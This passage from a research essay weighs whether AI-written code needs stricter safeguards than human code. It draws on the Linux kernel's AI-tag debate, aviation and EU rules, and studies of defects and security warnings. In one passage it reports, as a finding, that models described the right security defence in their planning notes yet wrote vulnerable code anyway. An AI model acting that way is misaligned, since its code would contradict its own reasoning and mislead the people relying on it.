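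Vlastimil Babka, another maintainer, explained in the July 2026 thread *Simplify attribution* that because nobody can prove an unlabelled patch came from a model, the rule penalises people who disclose AI use, and they learn to stop disclosing it. Stoakes (2026) agreed that maintainers should be free to reject what looks like careless AI output, but didn't want to lose the tag. Krzysztof Kozlowski then said that tagging a reasonable patch only caused "unnecessary prejudice", since he trusts or distrusts the person, not the tool. Stoakes answered that some information is better than none. The tag had given Stoakes an easy way to raise the subject of AI use with a contributor, and Stoakes expected people to take its removal as permission to do whatever they liked.

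Experience with the tag weakened support for it. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, opposed removing it in July because it was "useful already for many patches in my subsystems". By October he supported removing it, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026).

The argument about concealment is strong for projects that accept work from strangers but much weaker inside a company. An employer can provide the coding tools and have them record what they generate. Google reports that AI generates 75% of its new code, which it could hardly do without some such record. If engineers use the tools they are given, a company can treat AI-written code differently without relying on them to disclose it.

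### Rules fitted to passing models

The tag also shows how quickly a rule about AI can become outdated. Its original format included the agent's name and the model's version, according to a July 2026 proposal to delete it. Theodore Ts'o objected that some developers were using unreleased models whose names weren't public, and that the surrounding tool now mattered as well as the model. By September, the Linux kernel's guidance called only for the word "LLM", and the current version doesn't mention the tag.

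Judgements about what models can do have gone out of date just as fast. In June 2025 Aitel and Geer saw many obstacles to models matching even an average person at finding bugs by reading code. They said that working out whether a known flaw was exploitable in a particular setting was "firmly beyond current AI capabilities". The kernel's current instructions for AI-assisted bug hunting are based on the assumption that, with rare exceptions, an assistant that can find a bug can also fix it. A safeguard designed around the weaknesses of 2025 could now take up reviewers' time with mistakes that models seldom make.

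A special rule for AI-written code could avoid becoming outdated if it expired or required regular review. Treating AI-written code like human code could also become outdated if new models made mistakes that existing checks don't catch. A common standard can handle both kinds of change only if it sets a result to achieve, such as surviving a given set of hostile inputs, and somebody updates those inputs as new kinds of failure appear.

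### Harm compared with benefit

Supporters of one standard can accept the arithmetic in the case for stronger safeguards and still question its conclusion. In that example, a firm's output grew fivefold and its escaped defects rose from 100 to 250. If the extra code is as useful per line as the old code, the benefit also grew fivefold, and customers now encounter 50 escaped defects for the same amount of useful software that used to come with 100.

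If output, defect density and benefit change by factors of *g*, *q* and *b*, harm per unit of benefit changes by a factor of *g × q / b*, as long as the escape rate and the harm from each defect stay the same. In the example, *g × q* is 2.5, so harm per unit of benefit falls only if benefit grows by a factor of more than 2.5.

People can still gain overall when benefit grows more slowly than harm. Suppose the original software was worth $3 million a year to its users, and each escaped defect costs $10,000. Harm rises from $1 million to $2.5 million, so the extra code has to add at least $1.5 million of benefit, an increase of half. If benefit grows to between 1.5 and 2.5 times its original level, each unit of benefit comes with more harm than before, but the net benefit is larger.

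The reply fails if the extra code isn't very useful. Willison worries about odd features that are easy to build, and Chen and Stratton found that review limits how much extra coding becomes finished software. Both are reasons to expect benefit to grow more slowly than lines of code. In the example, people would be worse off if a fivefold rise in code brought only 40% more benefit.

It also fails for people who bear the harm and get none of the benefit. If outsiders suffer 40% of the damage, their losses rise from $400,000 to $1 million a year. The customers' gains could easily cover that, but outsiders will be compensated only if somebody makes the firm pay them. If all the new code goes into one product, customers whose data is in that product depend on a system with 2.5 times as many escaped defects, any of which might let an attacker in.

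None of these failures depends on AI. If a firm reached the same output by hiring more programmers, with the old defect density and escape rate, it would also let through 500 defects a year instead of 250, and its neighbours would have twice as much reason to complain. So where the reply fails, the remedy is to charge the firm for the harm or to check all its code better.

### Whether authorship adds information

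People who favour one standard think authorship should affect how strictly a team checks a change only if it still helps predict harm once the team knows the change's programming language, its size, the component it affects, and who can reach that component. A reviewer can usually find these out easily, and nobody gains much by hiding them. If AI-written and human-written changes that match on all four are equally harmful, knowing that AI wrote a change doesn't help the team decide how strictly to check it.

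A comparison of AI-written and human-written code can mislead badly if it doesn't account for what the code is used for. Suppose teams use AI mostly for public web pages and write most of their internal tools by hand, and that changes to web pages cause more harm whoever makes them. AI-written code would then look more harmful overall, even if it were as safe as human-written code of the same kind.

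| | AI-written changes | Harmful | Human-written changes | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | 800 | 40 (5%) | 200 | 10 (5%) |
| Internal tools | 200 | 2 (1%) | 800 | 8 (1%) |
| All changes | 1,000 | 42 (4.2%) | 1,000 | 18 (1.8%) |

Overall, the AI-written changes look more than twice as harmful as the human-written ones, but within each kind of software there is no difference. If teams give AI only easy and unimportant work, a simple comparison will instead make it look safer than it is.

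Some experienced reviewers already act as though authorship passes the test. In the kernel's July discussion of the tag, one wrote that knowing about AI use helps to decide how to review a patch and how urgently, and another agreed. They may be using authorship as a clue to whether anybody has read the code, which matters more. Chehab proposed that the kernel reject non-trivial patches that nobody has reviewed and modified, with an exemption for small jobs such as spelling corrections. But a reviewer can't see whether a contributor read the code before sending it. If people read AI-written code less carefully than code they typed themselves, authorship will predict harm even after a team has allowed for the four visible facts, and so will be worth knowing.

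The test requires records of who wrote what, and the position's own policy conflicts with that requirement. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, complains that without the tag nobody will be able to tell whether a terrible defect in the kernel came from a language model. Constantin's *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest* (2026) made a related point a month before the Prague meeting. Torvalds had joked that AI was easy to blame for an unusually large test release, and the tag offered a way to check, but nobody did.

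The check would not have revealed much. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 patches involved AI but only 100 carry the tag, which roughly matches the kernel's count and Airlie's guess. Suppose also that 6% of AI-assisted patches cause trouble, compared with 3% of the others. The tagged group then has 6 bad patches in 100. The untagged group has 48 bad patches among its 800 AI-assisted ones and 3 among its 100 human ones, or 51 in 900, which is 5.7%. Anyone comparing the two groups' rates would probably conclude that authorship made no difference, even though AI-assisted patches were twice as likely to cause trouble. The kernel therefore lost little usable evidence by dropping the tag. Better evidence will probably have to come from controlled experiments, or from companies whose tools record authorship automatically.

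### The comparison with compilers

Some people go much further than Torvalds. The Trail of Bits essay describes an industry conference in New York where people repeatedly said that developers will soon never need to look at code again. On this view, AI-written code will become like compiler output, which hardly anyone reads.

The essay replies that only compilers guarantee to preserve a program's meaning. A compiler may implement an addition in different ways, but if the program doesn't add, the compiler has a bug. A request in English, such as "fix the authentication bug", doesn't specify which system is involved or what would count as fixed, and a model may fill those gaps differently each time.

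Even a precise request can go wrong. In the essay's test, three leading models of late 2025 were asked to translate a C function that adds one to a whole number into Python. All three produced `return n + 1`, which looks identical. In C, adding one to the largest number the variable can hold has no defined result, so the program may crash or the value may jump to a large negative number. In Python the number simply grows. The models were at fault for not flagging this difference. But the essay concedes that no exact translation is possible without knowing what the original programmer intended, so a person would have had to ask too.

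In the essay's other, more telling case, Vendetect, the essay author's tool for detecting copied code, crashed for a user, who asked Claude to find the cause. Claude blamed a function that calls itself repeatedly, which can exhaust a program's memory, and submitted a rewrite. The rewrite stopped the crash, but the tool then produced empty results and failed its tests. The crash had come from two of the user's files, not the function. Their names differed only in capitalization, so the operating system could not tell them apart.

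An existing test suite and a reviewer who knew the program were enough to catch the mistake. The essay advises treating a model's output like the work of a junior developer who is new to the project, and reviewing and testing all of it. Teams already apply this standard to people. The essay adds that models are "not even close" to a human error rate, but this was a practitioner's impression of models that newer ones have since replaced.

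Torvalds used compilers to make a narrower point, that using a tool doesn't show that a programmer lacks understanding. His own practice fits this. In October 2026 he posted a set of changes meant to stop processors from slowing one another down when many of them read the same file. Slashdot reports that Claude Code wrote the program, its tests and a first draft of the documentation under his direction, and that he ran the speed measurements himself. Neither the tool nor Torvalds's name exempted the patch from review, and other developers found a race condition in it, a fault that appears only when two operations happen in an unlucky order.

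### Rules that apply to any author

Several existing rules come close to the common standard that this position calls for. They differ in what makes the requirements stricter.

| Rule | What it requires | What makes it stricter | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel guidance | A person who reviews, signs and answers for every change | How much a tool generated, and each maintainer's judgement | In force; the AI tag has gone |
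| DO-178C, for aircraft software | Evidence that the code meets its requirements and contains nothing else | How much harm a failure would do | Published in 2011 and still in use |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Secure design, security updates and reports of exploited flaws | What the product does | Reporting duties from 11 September 2026; most others from 11 December 2027 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Compensation for harm from defective products | Not graded; the test is the safety people are entitled to expect | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

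The kernel's rules are less neutral than Torvalds wanted. In the thread *Provide guidelines for tool-generated content*, Torvalds (2025) argued that the rules should not treat AI "as anything special at all", because developers had used automatic tools to rewrite code for years and already described them in their patches. The resulting guidelines cover older tools as well as chatbots, and Hansen (2026), who added them, wrote in the file's *History log* that they contained "fundamentally no new or unique rules". But under these guidelines, contributors should still explain which tools they used and how, and a maintainer may demand extra tests for generated code or reject it outright. Contributors should also expect more scrutiny the more of a patch a tool generated.

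The Linux kernel has a separate document, *AI Coding Assistants*, that applies only to AI. Only a person may sign off a change, certifying that they have the right to submit it. An assistant must never send anything itself. If it finds a non-trivial bug, it must try to demonstrate the bug, write a fix, test the fix and say what it could not test. These steps respond to the many unverified reports that wasted maintainers' time. In practice, the kernel has one standard for finished code and extra rules for using AI to produce it.

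Aircraft software is a clearer example, because its requirements depend on what a failure would do and not on who wrote the code. DO-178C, which US and European regulators accept as a way to show that such software is safe, sorts programs into five levels by the effect of a failure. Developers have to meet 71 objectives at level A, where a failure could bring down the aircraft, and 26 at level D, where it would be a minor problem. They have none to meet at level E, where a failure would not affect safety. At level A, they also have to show by testing that each condition in every decision in the code can change that decision's outcome on its own.

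DO-178C also lets engineers use a tool that writes code without proving that the tool is reliable, provided they verify everything it produces. If they want to skip any of that checking because they trust the tool, they first have to qualify it, which for level A software is about as demanding as certifying the aircraft software. A language model could therefore write flight software today under the ordinary rules, as long as engineers verified all of its output. The standard limits how far they can trust compilers too. At level A, they have to verify any instructions a compiler adds that they cannot trace back to the source code.

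The two EU laws cover far more software and require less. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the maker of an ordinary connected product can assess its own compliance, but the maker of a firewall needs an outside assessor. Any manufacturer that learns of an attack exploiting a flaw in its product must send a first warning to the authorities within 24 hours. The Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and lets anyone the software injures claim compensation without proving negligence, even if they never bought or used it. The directive does not exempt code that a model wrote.

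That directive answers part of the objection about third parties, because a firm that has to pay injured outsiders can no longer ignore their losses. It covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files. A breach of privacy or a purely financial loss does not by itself create a claim, so customers whose balances leaked through the flawed web page described earlier would have to rely on other laws, such as data protection law. Both EU laws also exclude software that people give away outside any commercial activity, so a hobbyist can vibe code an app and share it for free without meeting the requirements of either law.

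## Controlled comparisons of AI and human code

A company that compares its AI-written and human-written changes can't easily tell whether a difference comes from who wrote the code or from the task. Researchers can remove that doubt by giving people and AI the same task. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, did this by pairing 787,562 human-written functions with language models' versions of the same functions. A function is a named piece of a program that does one job, such as working out the tax on an order.

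### The same function written twice

The human functions came from about 34,000 public GitHub projects: 285,249 in Python, 221,795 in Java and 280,518 in C. Each had a short description of what it should do. The researchers gave a language model only this description and the function's opening line, which states its name and inputs. The model wrote its own version in one attempt and couldn't run the code to check whether it worked.

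DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and an OpenAI model each attempted every function. The OpenAI model was GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, for Python and Java, and gpt-oss-20B, a small open model, for C. All four are far weaker than the coding models of late 2026.

The researchers then ran the same static analysers on every version. Pylint checked the Python, PMD the Java and Clang-Tidy the C, with the rules about layout, naming and documentation turned off. Semgrep searched all three languages for security weaknesses. Because each language has a different defect analyser with different rules, the results can be used to compare authors within a language but not to compare languages.

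| Language | Author | Average lines per function | Functions with a defect warning | Functions with a security warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Human | 12.8 | 55.5% | 5.6% |
| | GPT-3.5 | 6.8 | 38.7% | 8.0% |
| | DeepSeek-Coder | 5.7 | 61.0% | 8.0% |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder | 7.2 | 62.5% | 5.7% |
| Java | Human | 14.1 | 34.3% | 3.0% |
| | GPT-3.5 | 9.0 | 35.3% | 8.2% |
| | DeepSeek-Coder | 7.6 | 69.9% | 19.6% |
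| | Qwen2.5-Coder | 6.8 | 27.2% | 6.1% |
| C | Human | 26.4 | 45.9% | 8.9% |
| | gpt-oss-20B | 14.5 | 42.4% | 9.4% |
| | DeepSeek-Coder | 7.1 | 49.3% | 9.1% |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder | 12.5 | 46.0% | 6.7% |

In every language, at least one model had a lower rate of defect warnings than the human programmers and at least one had a higher rate. The models did worse on security. In Python and Java, every model had a higher rate of security weaknesses than the human programmers, and in Java the models' rates were 2 to 6.5 times as high. In C, two models had slightly higher rates than the human programmers and Qwen had a lower one. Qwen's rate may be lower partly because about 16% of its C answers were empty or malformed, and Semgrep can't find weaknesses in those.

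Averaging across models can mislead. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025), an earlier paper by the same team, covered only Python and Java. It reported that the models produced, on average, about 22,000 more defective Java functions than people did. DeepSeek-Coder accounts for that excess, since GPT-3.5 was only about 2,000 above the human count and Qwen was almost 16,000 below it. The models also produced, on average, about 18,000 more Java functions with vulnerabilities than people did. That result is more robust because all three models did worse than people.

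Improta and colleagues also overstate one finding. They say AI code has substantially more defects than human code in Python and Java, but in each language only one of the three models produced code that drew more warnings in total than the human code.

### What the warnings were about

Many of these warnings flag code that would never make a program misbehave. In Python, almost half of the 429,247 warnings about human code came from one rule, which flags code that uses a part of another component whose name starts with an underscore. By convention, the underscore marks that part as internal, but open-source programmers often ignore the convention on purpose. In C, the most common warning about human code applies to functions that take two inputs of the same type side by side, because a caller could swap them by mistake. The standard copying function that appeared in Heartbleed has this form,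 as do many other C functions.

The models' most typical fault was an input that the function accepts and never uses. Qwen's Python had about 213,000 of these, compared with 27,000 in the human code. The analyser reports an unused input the same way whether it is harmless clutter or something the function needed. For example, if a function for calculating a delivery charge accepts the customer's country but never uses it, every foreign order gets the wrong price.

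The security warnings are more relevant, and they differed in type as well as number. In Python, the models' extra warnings were largely for command injection, where text from a user runs as a command on the server. Semgrep flagged 2,243 cases in the human code and 13,419 in GPT-3.5's. In Java, DeepSeek-Coder's code wrote sensitive information to log files about eight times as often as human code did. It also contained a lot of debugging code, which programmers use during development and should remove before release.

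These differences matter to a team deciding what to check, whether or not it thinks AI-written code needs stronger safeguards. A reviewer of human-written Java might look first for tangled logic, since that was the most frequent warning in human code. For AI-written Java, Improta and colleagues suggest looking for missing input checks, passwords written into the code and leftover debugging output.

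### Fewer severe warnings in C

Semgrep also rates how dangerous each weakness is. In Java, the human functions had 889 warnings in the two most severe classes. Qwen's had 1,409, GPT-3.5's had about seven times the human number, and DeepSeek-Coder's had almost eleven times. In C, however, the human functions had 13,565 such warnings, more than those from DeepSeek-Coder (11,491), Qwen (6,580) or gpt-oss (5,941).

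Most of the extra warnings in the human code were for buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than fits in the memory set aside for it. C leaves programmers to manage memory by hand, so this mistake is easy to make, and attackers have exploited it for decades. The human code had 29,164 warnings for classic buffer overflows, while the models' code had between 14,231 and 22,454. The models' code had more warnings for race conditions, with as many as 6,593 in DeepSeek-Coder's code compared with 3,089 in the human code. Two of the three models also had more warnings for command injection.

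Requiring extra security checks for AI-written code in every language would therefore have made sense for the Java code in this study but missed much of the danger in the C code. However, the C result depends partly on the counting method.

### Per function or per line

Human functions in C were almost twice as long as gpt-oss's, and longer code gives an analyser more to object to. Dividing the study's totals first by the number of functions and then by their average length gives these approximate rates:

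| Warnings in C code | Human, per 1,000 functions | gpt-oss, per 1,000 functions | Human, per 1,000 lines | gpt-oss, per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects | 801 | 680 | 30 | 47 |
| All security weaknesses | 207 | 172 | 7.8 | 11.8 |
| Severe security weaknesses | 48 | 21 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

A thousand functions written by gpt-oss contain 680 defect warnings, 15% fewer than the 801 in a thousand human functions. But gpt-oss's functions are shorter, totaling about 14,500 lines compared with about 26,400, so its code has over 50% more warnings per thousand lines (47 compared with 30).

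Code from gpt-oss has a lower rate of severe warnings than human code by both measures, but its advantage shrinks from 56% per function to about 20% per line. Qwen and DeepSeek-Coder have an advantage only per function. Per line, Qwen's rate of severe warnings is at least as high as the human rate, and DeepSeek-Coder's is about three times as high. The reversal in C therefore holds for warnings per function, but for Qwen and DeepSeek-Coder it comes from writing less code.

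If both versions do the whole job, the count per function is the right one to use, because it corresponds to *V × d* for a fixed task.

Improta and colleagues suspect that the models' functions are incomplete, and think the missing lines are mostly error handling, unusual cases and input checks. Running almost 800,000 functions was impractical, so they don't know which human or AI versions worked. Suppose the gpt-oss functions were incomplete and had to be extended to human length. If the added lines drew warnings at the same rate as the rest, there would be about 1,240 warnings per thousand functions, 55% more than the human total of 801. If the short versions were already complete, the figure would stay at 680, below the human total. The comparison therefore can't show which code is better unless it's known what the short versions left out.

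Code that leaves out a check can also look cleaner than it is. The static analyzer Coverity, for example, had no rule to detect the missing check that caused Heartbleed. A comparison that relies on static analysis will tend to undercount the flaws in code by any author who forgets such checks.

The choice of rules can also change the result. GPT-3.5's Python had about 95 defect warnings per thousand lines, and the human Python had about 118. Without the rule about underscores, the human code had fewer warnings, with about 62 per thousand lines compared with about 92 for GPT-3.5.

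### A newer model on 600 difficult tasks

Because the three original models were old, Improta and colleagues added a smaller test with Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026. They gave it 200 tasks in each language and compared its answers with the human functions for the same tasks.

| Language | Defect warning, human | Defect warning, Claude | Security warning, human | Security warning, Claude | Severe, human | Severe, Claude |
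|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 62.0% | 63.0% | 15.5% | 28.0% | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| Java | 57.5% | 64.5% | 12.5% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| C | 72.0% | 68.5% | 40.0% | 46.5% | 15.0% | 14.0% |

Claude's functions were nearly as long as the human ones in Python and Java, and 79% as long in C, so the problem of length mostly disappears. The difference in defects also mostly disappears, with 933 defect warnings for Claude's code and 947 for the human code across the 600 tasks.

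Claude's functions still had security problems more often than the human ones (30.2% against 22.7%). The difference was statistically clear only in Python. It was borderline in C and could easily be chance in Java. In Python, 15 of Claude's 200 functions had severe problems, compared with three of the human ones, and command injection was again among the main causes.

Even this gap is hard to interpret because of how the researchers chose the tasks. They took them from a collection of 27,346, which included a task only if at least two of the earlier models had each drawn three or more warnings on it, including some of the same type. They set no such condition for the human code. Suppose people and models each make a security mistake on 10% of ordinary tasks, but on different ones. On tasks chosen because earlier models failed them, a new model with similar habits might fail half, while people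 would still fail about 10%. The model would look five times worse, even though people and models were equally good overall.

So Claude's code had about as many defects as human code, even though the selection of tasks worked against Claude. Claude's code drew more security warnings, but that gap is probably smaller on everyday work. Nobody has published the same comparison for Claude on a random sample of tasks.

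The human code had another advantage in both parts of the study. It came from public projects, many of them popular, where colleagues could review a function and users could report its faults before the researchers collected it. The models' versions were first drafts, so the study compared human code after some checking with AI code before any. A fairer test would compare two first drafts or put the AI code through the same review. However, the models may have seen some of the original functions during training, which would have made their versions more like the human ones and hidden part of any real difference.

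### Security tests that invite a flaw

Much of the public alarm about AI-written code comes from tests that involve no human programmers. The best known is run by Veracode, a company that sells tools for finding and fixing security flaws. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) describes 80 tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and C#, with prompts that don't mention security. The model can write the code for each task in a secure or an insecure way, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025).

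Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (July 2026) reported an average pass rate of 56%, much the same as a year earlier. Pass rates for the 11 new models ranged from 50% to 68%, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scoring highest. Models passed about 63% of Python tasks but only 30% of Java tasks.

An update on 29 October covered 18 models and raised the average to 62%. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol shared first place with 73%. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, compared the results for each type of flaw:

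| Type of flaw | Passed, July 2026 | Passed, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% |

Cross-site scripting happens when a web page displays a visitor's text in a way that lets it run as code in other people's browsers. Programmers usually prevent this with a standard function that treats the text as plain text, and a model can learn to use it. In log injection, an attacker enters text that forges an entry in the program's log, for instance a name containing a line break. Vonk points out that no single function prevents this. The programmer has to trace the text through the whole application to see whether anything cleans it before it reaches the log.

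The rise from 56% to 62% may overstate the improvement. Vonk found that the 18 models' scores average 62%, but the scores for the four types of flaw average only about 50%, and Veracode doesn't explain the difference. The same calculation for July gives about 49%. Veracode also tested a different set of models in October, so part of the rise may come from stronger models joining the list. Veracode (2026) presented 73% as a clear advance on a previous high of 68%, but Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier. The best score has therefore risen by one point in a year, during which models became far better at programming in general.

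In July 2026, Ilya Kabanov, who writes the publication The Weather Report, found a similar gap between working code and secure code. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports that Kabanov gave 200 tasks to Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Some were short pieces of code from the CyberSecEval benchmark. Others came from SusVibes, which places the model inside a real open-source project at a point where the project once had a vulnerability. Checkmarx, another seller of security tools, paid for the work and says it neither designed the tests nor influenced the conclusions.

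The models produced working code in 83% to 95% of cases, up from 44% to 61% for an earlier generation, but only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was about. Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to explain the insecure code, because the models could often name the right defence when asked directly. In several cases, a model described that defence in its planning notes and then wrote the vulnerable version anyway.

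Kabanov also tried to close the gap. Telling a model to follow good security practice added one to eight percentage points on the tasks set in real projects. Asking it to reason harder didn't improve security and halved the number of working solutions. Making it first write down how an attacker might proceed raised the share of working and secure answers to 43–49%, and adding a separate security review afterwards raised it to 47–56%. Using both steps took four to five times as much computing as generating the code alone.

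This evidence suggests that a team gains little from adding a line to the prompt and a good deal from a separate review, even if a model does the reviewing. It doesn't show whether human-written code would gain less from the same treatment.

### The missing human baseline

Neither Veracode nor Kabanov gave the tasks to people. A 38% failure rate supports the authorship claim only if competent programmers, working from the same prompts with no mention of security, would fail less often. If they failed 20% of the time, AI-written code would be about twice as bad on these tasks, but if they failed 60% of the time, it would be much better. For example, the models fail almost nine times in ten on log injection, but plenty of programmers also write a customer's name to a log without thinking about line breaks, and no one has measured how many would do so on these tasks.

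Each SusVibes task comes from a real project that once contained a vulnerability, and in older projects people presumably wrote it. The original programmers' success rate at the first attempt was therefore zero by construction. Because the benchmark selects for people's failures, the models' success rate of one third doesn't show that they are better than people. Their failure rate of two thirds doesn't show that people are safer, either.

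Tasks of this kind are also weak evidence of how often flaws occur in ordinary work. If one change in 50 involved the sort of choice that Veracode tests, a 38% failure rate would produce such a flaw in fewer than 1% of changes. Improta and colleagues did not select functions for their security relevance, and in Python only 6% to 8% of the models' versions had any security warning, although the models were much older than those in Veracode's table.

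*Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62% in Veracode's summer test. It therefore failed 38% of the tasks, which sounds alarming without a human baseline. On the 600 difficult tasks, Claude's code drew a security warning 30% of the time, and the human code drew one 23% of the time. Only the difference of seven or eight percentage points bears on whether AI-written code needs stronger safeguards than human-written code, while the 23% rate for human code is a reason to check all code, whoever wrote it.

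Both companies that paid for these tests sell products that find security flaws, and would gain if more customers worried about AI-written code. This interest doesn't make the measurements wrong, but it may help explain why the companies measured how often models fail and not how often people do. Finding that people fail just as often would weaken the argument for buying a tool because of AI.

### Programmers with and without an assistant

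Trials that give an AI assistant to some programmers and not to others include a human baseline. They also come closer to professional work, because a person has handled the resulting code. They measure a person and a model working together.

In the best-known early trial, people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one, and were also more likely to believe that their code was secure. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) gave security-related programming tasks to 47 people, 33 of whom could use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex. People who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts wrote more secure code. The comparison group had only 14 people, so one person's answer to a task changed the group's score on that task by about seven percentage points.

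*Lost at C* (Sandoval et al., 2023) reports a milder result from a trial with 58 students. The students wrote a shopping list program in C, a task that requires careful handling of memory, and some had a Codex-based assistant. Those with the assistant introduced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than those without it. The two trials' results are compatible because one used tasks chosen for their security pitfalls, such as encrypting a message, and the other used an ordinary exercise. Both trials tested assistants that only suggested code and used models now several generations old, so they provide little evidence about an agent that writes, runs and revises a whole program.

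*Echoes of AI* (Borg et al., 2025) studied how AI assistance affects later work on the code. The experiment had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI assistance and some without. In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned the resulting code to new developers, who had to extend it without AI. If assisted code were harder to understand, these developers should have taken longer or produced worse work.

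They did neither to any significant degree, although the first group had finished a median of 31% faster with AI. This result counts against the idea that AI-assisted code is generally harder to maintain, at least for a single feature that a developer has supervised. It is less informative about the software described earlier, in which an agent adds features for months and nobody keeps the whole design in mind. The trial measured how easily people could change the code and did not test for security flaws.

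In a January 2026 trial, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 developers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half the developers used an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the assisted group scored 50% on average and the others 67%, with the widest gap on questions about debugging. The assisted group was not significantly faster. The trial didn't compare the safety of the code, but it is relevant to the escape rate *e*. Some projects, such as the Linux kernel, require contributors to understand what they submit, and these results suggest that an assistant can make that requirement harder to meet even for people who write the code themselves with its help.

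## Defects in AI code that people have published

In most of the controlled comparisons, the AI's code went straight from the model to the analyser. In real projects, a programmer might reject two versions of a function, edit the third and submit it to a colleague, who may want more changes before merging it. Studies of published code therefore measure *d* and *e* together. They examine code closer to what users run, but researchers need a way to tell which published code came from AI.

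### Signs that AI wrote the code

Researchers use three kinds of evidence to identify AI-written code. Some programmers leave a comment in the code, such as "generated by ChatGPT". Some tools add their name to a commit, as a co-author or through a bot's email address. Where neither exists, software can try to guess the author from the style of the code.

A comment or commit tag that marks code as AI-written is usually right, but much AI-written code has neither. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of security fixes, points out that a tag shows only that an agent took part in a commit, not who wrote which code, and that an agent's name may also be a person's. Claude and Devin, two of the most common agent names, are also ordinary first names.

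Missing labels also make the comparison group unreliable, as they did with the Linux kernel's tag, because unlabelled code can contain a lot that AI wrote. A fair comparison needs a human-written sample that is very unlikely to include any AI-written code.

### Old and new code from the same projects

In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by using human code written before each project adopted AI. Their comparison of published AI and human code is the most careful so far.

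The researchers searched GitHub for comments that joined one of six words, such as "by" or "using", to the name of one of 11 AI tools. Many results were irrelevant, since "using ChatGPT" may describe a program that sends questions to ChatGPT. They removed such cases with rules, gave the unclear ones to a language model and sorted the last few hundred by hand. This left 19,816 files that contained AI-written code, all from before 2026 and mostly from general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

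Next they worked out how much of each file the comment covered. A comment just above a function normally refers to that function, and one at the top of a file refers to the whole file. In spot checks of 100 functions and 100 files chosen this way, the comment did attribute 87 of the functions and 98 of the files to AI.

For each piece of AI-written code, they then looked for up to two pieces of human-written code of similar length, in the same project and language and from a nearby folder. The human code had to predate the first sign of AI in the project and come from a period when the project was mature and fairly stable in size. They found matches for 36,855 functions and other small units, and for 7,471 whole files. Matching within a project removes much of the distortion that arises when teams use AI for one kind of software and write another kind by hand.

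| Measure | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL alerts per thousand lines | 10.04 | 13.56 |
| High-risk CodeQL alerts per thousand lines | 0.514 | 0.52 |
| Duplicated lines | 14.3% | 27.6% |

AI-written code had 26% fewer alerts overall than human-written code and almost the same number of high-risk ones. It also contained fewer passwords and keys written directly into the code. The two groups hardly differed on dozens of measures of structure, such as how deeply conditions were nested.

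Roughly two-thirds of the gap in alerts comes from untidiness, namely values that the program stores but never uses and code that can never run. These made up 51.0% of the alerts on human code and 44.6% of those on AI code. Without them, human code had about 6.6 alerts per thousand lines and AI code about 5.6. Mature projects tend to collect unused code and values as people make changes, and the human code may have had longer to collect them.

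The high-risk alerts matter more for safeguards, and the near-tie hides differences between languages. AI-written code had more of them per line in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, fewer in C++, Java and Python, and a similar number in TypeScript. This is almost the reverse of what Improta and colleagues found when models and people wrote the same functions. In that study, the models' code had more severe warnings than people's in Java, and people's code had more per function in C. The two studies used different analysers and different models, and either difference could explain the reversal. But a team that wanted extra checks for AI-written code only in the languages where it is worse would make opposite choices for C and Java depending on which study it used.

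### More changes in the following months

Mao and colleagues also tracked the code after each commit. In the first week, AI-involved commits and the human commits matched with them had similar results. Over 30 and 90 days, more programmers worked on the AI-involved code, and they returned to it more often and changed more lines. Later commits described as fixes were also slightly more common. The averages were low, and a minority of commits that needed repeated attention accounted for most of the difference.

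AI-written code may contain faults that take weeks to show up and that a static analyser would miss. If so, the alert counts understate how many faults it has.

The way the researchers chose the human code could also produce this pattern. They took it from quiet periods, when the project changed little in size, but set no such condition for the AI-written code. Programmers change code less in quiet periods, whether a person or AI wrote it. A project that has just begun to use AI may also be starting on new features, which need adjusting. Comparing AI-written commits with human commits from equally busy periods would separate these explanations, but researchers would again have to find recent code that people certainly wrote.

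### Who labels AI-written code

Programmers who label a function "generated by ChatGPT" may be unusually careful. If they also check the function more thoroughly than other programmers do, the labelled code will be better than AI-written code in general.

Suppose one in five functions written by a model is faulty. Careful programmers find and repair three-quarters of these faults, and careless ones repair none. Careful programmers label 40% of their AI-written functions, and careless ones label 5%.

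| Programmers | AI-written functions published | Faulty | Labelled | Faulty among the labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 400 | 20 (5%) |
| Careless | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 50 | 10 (20%) |
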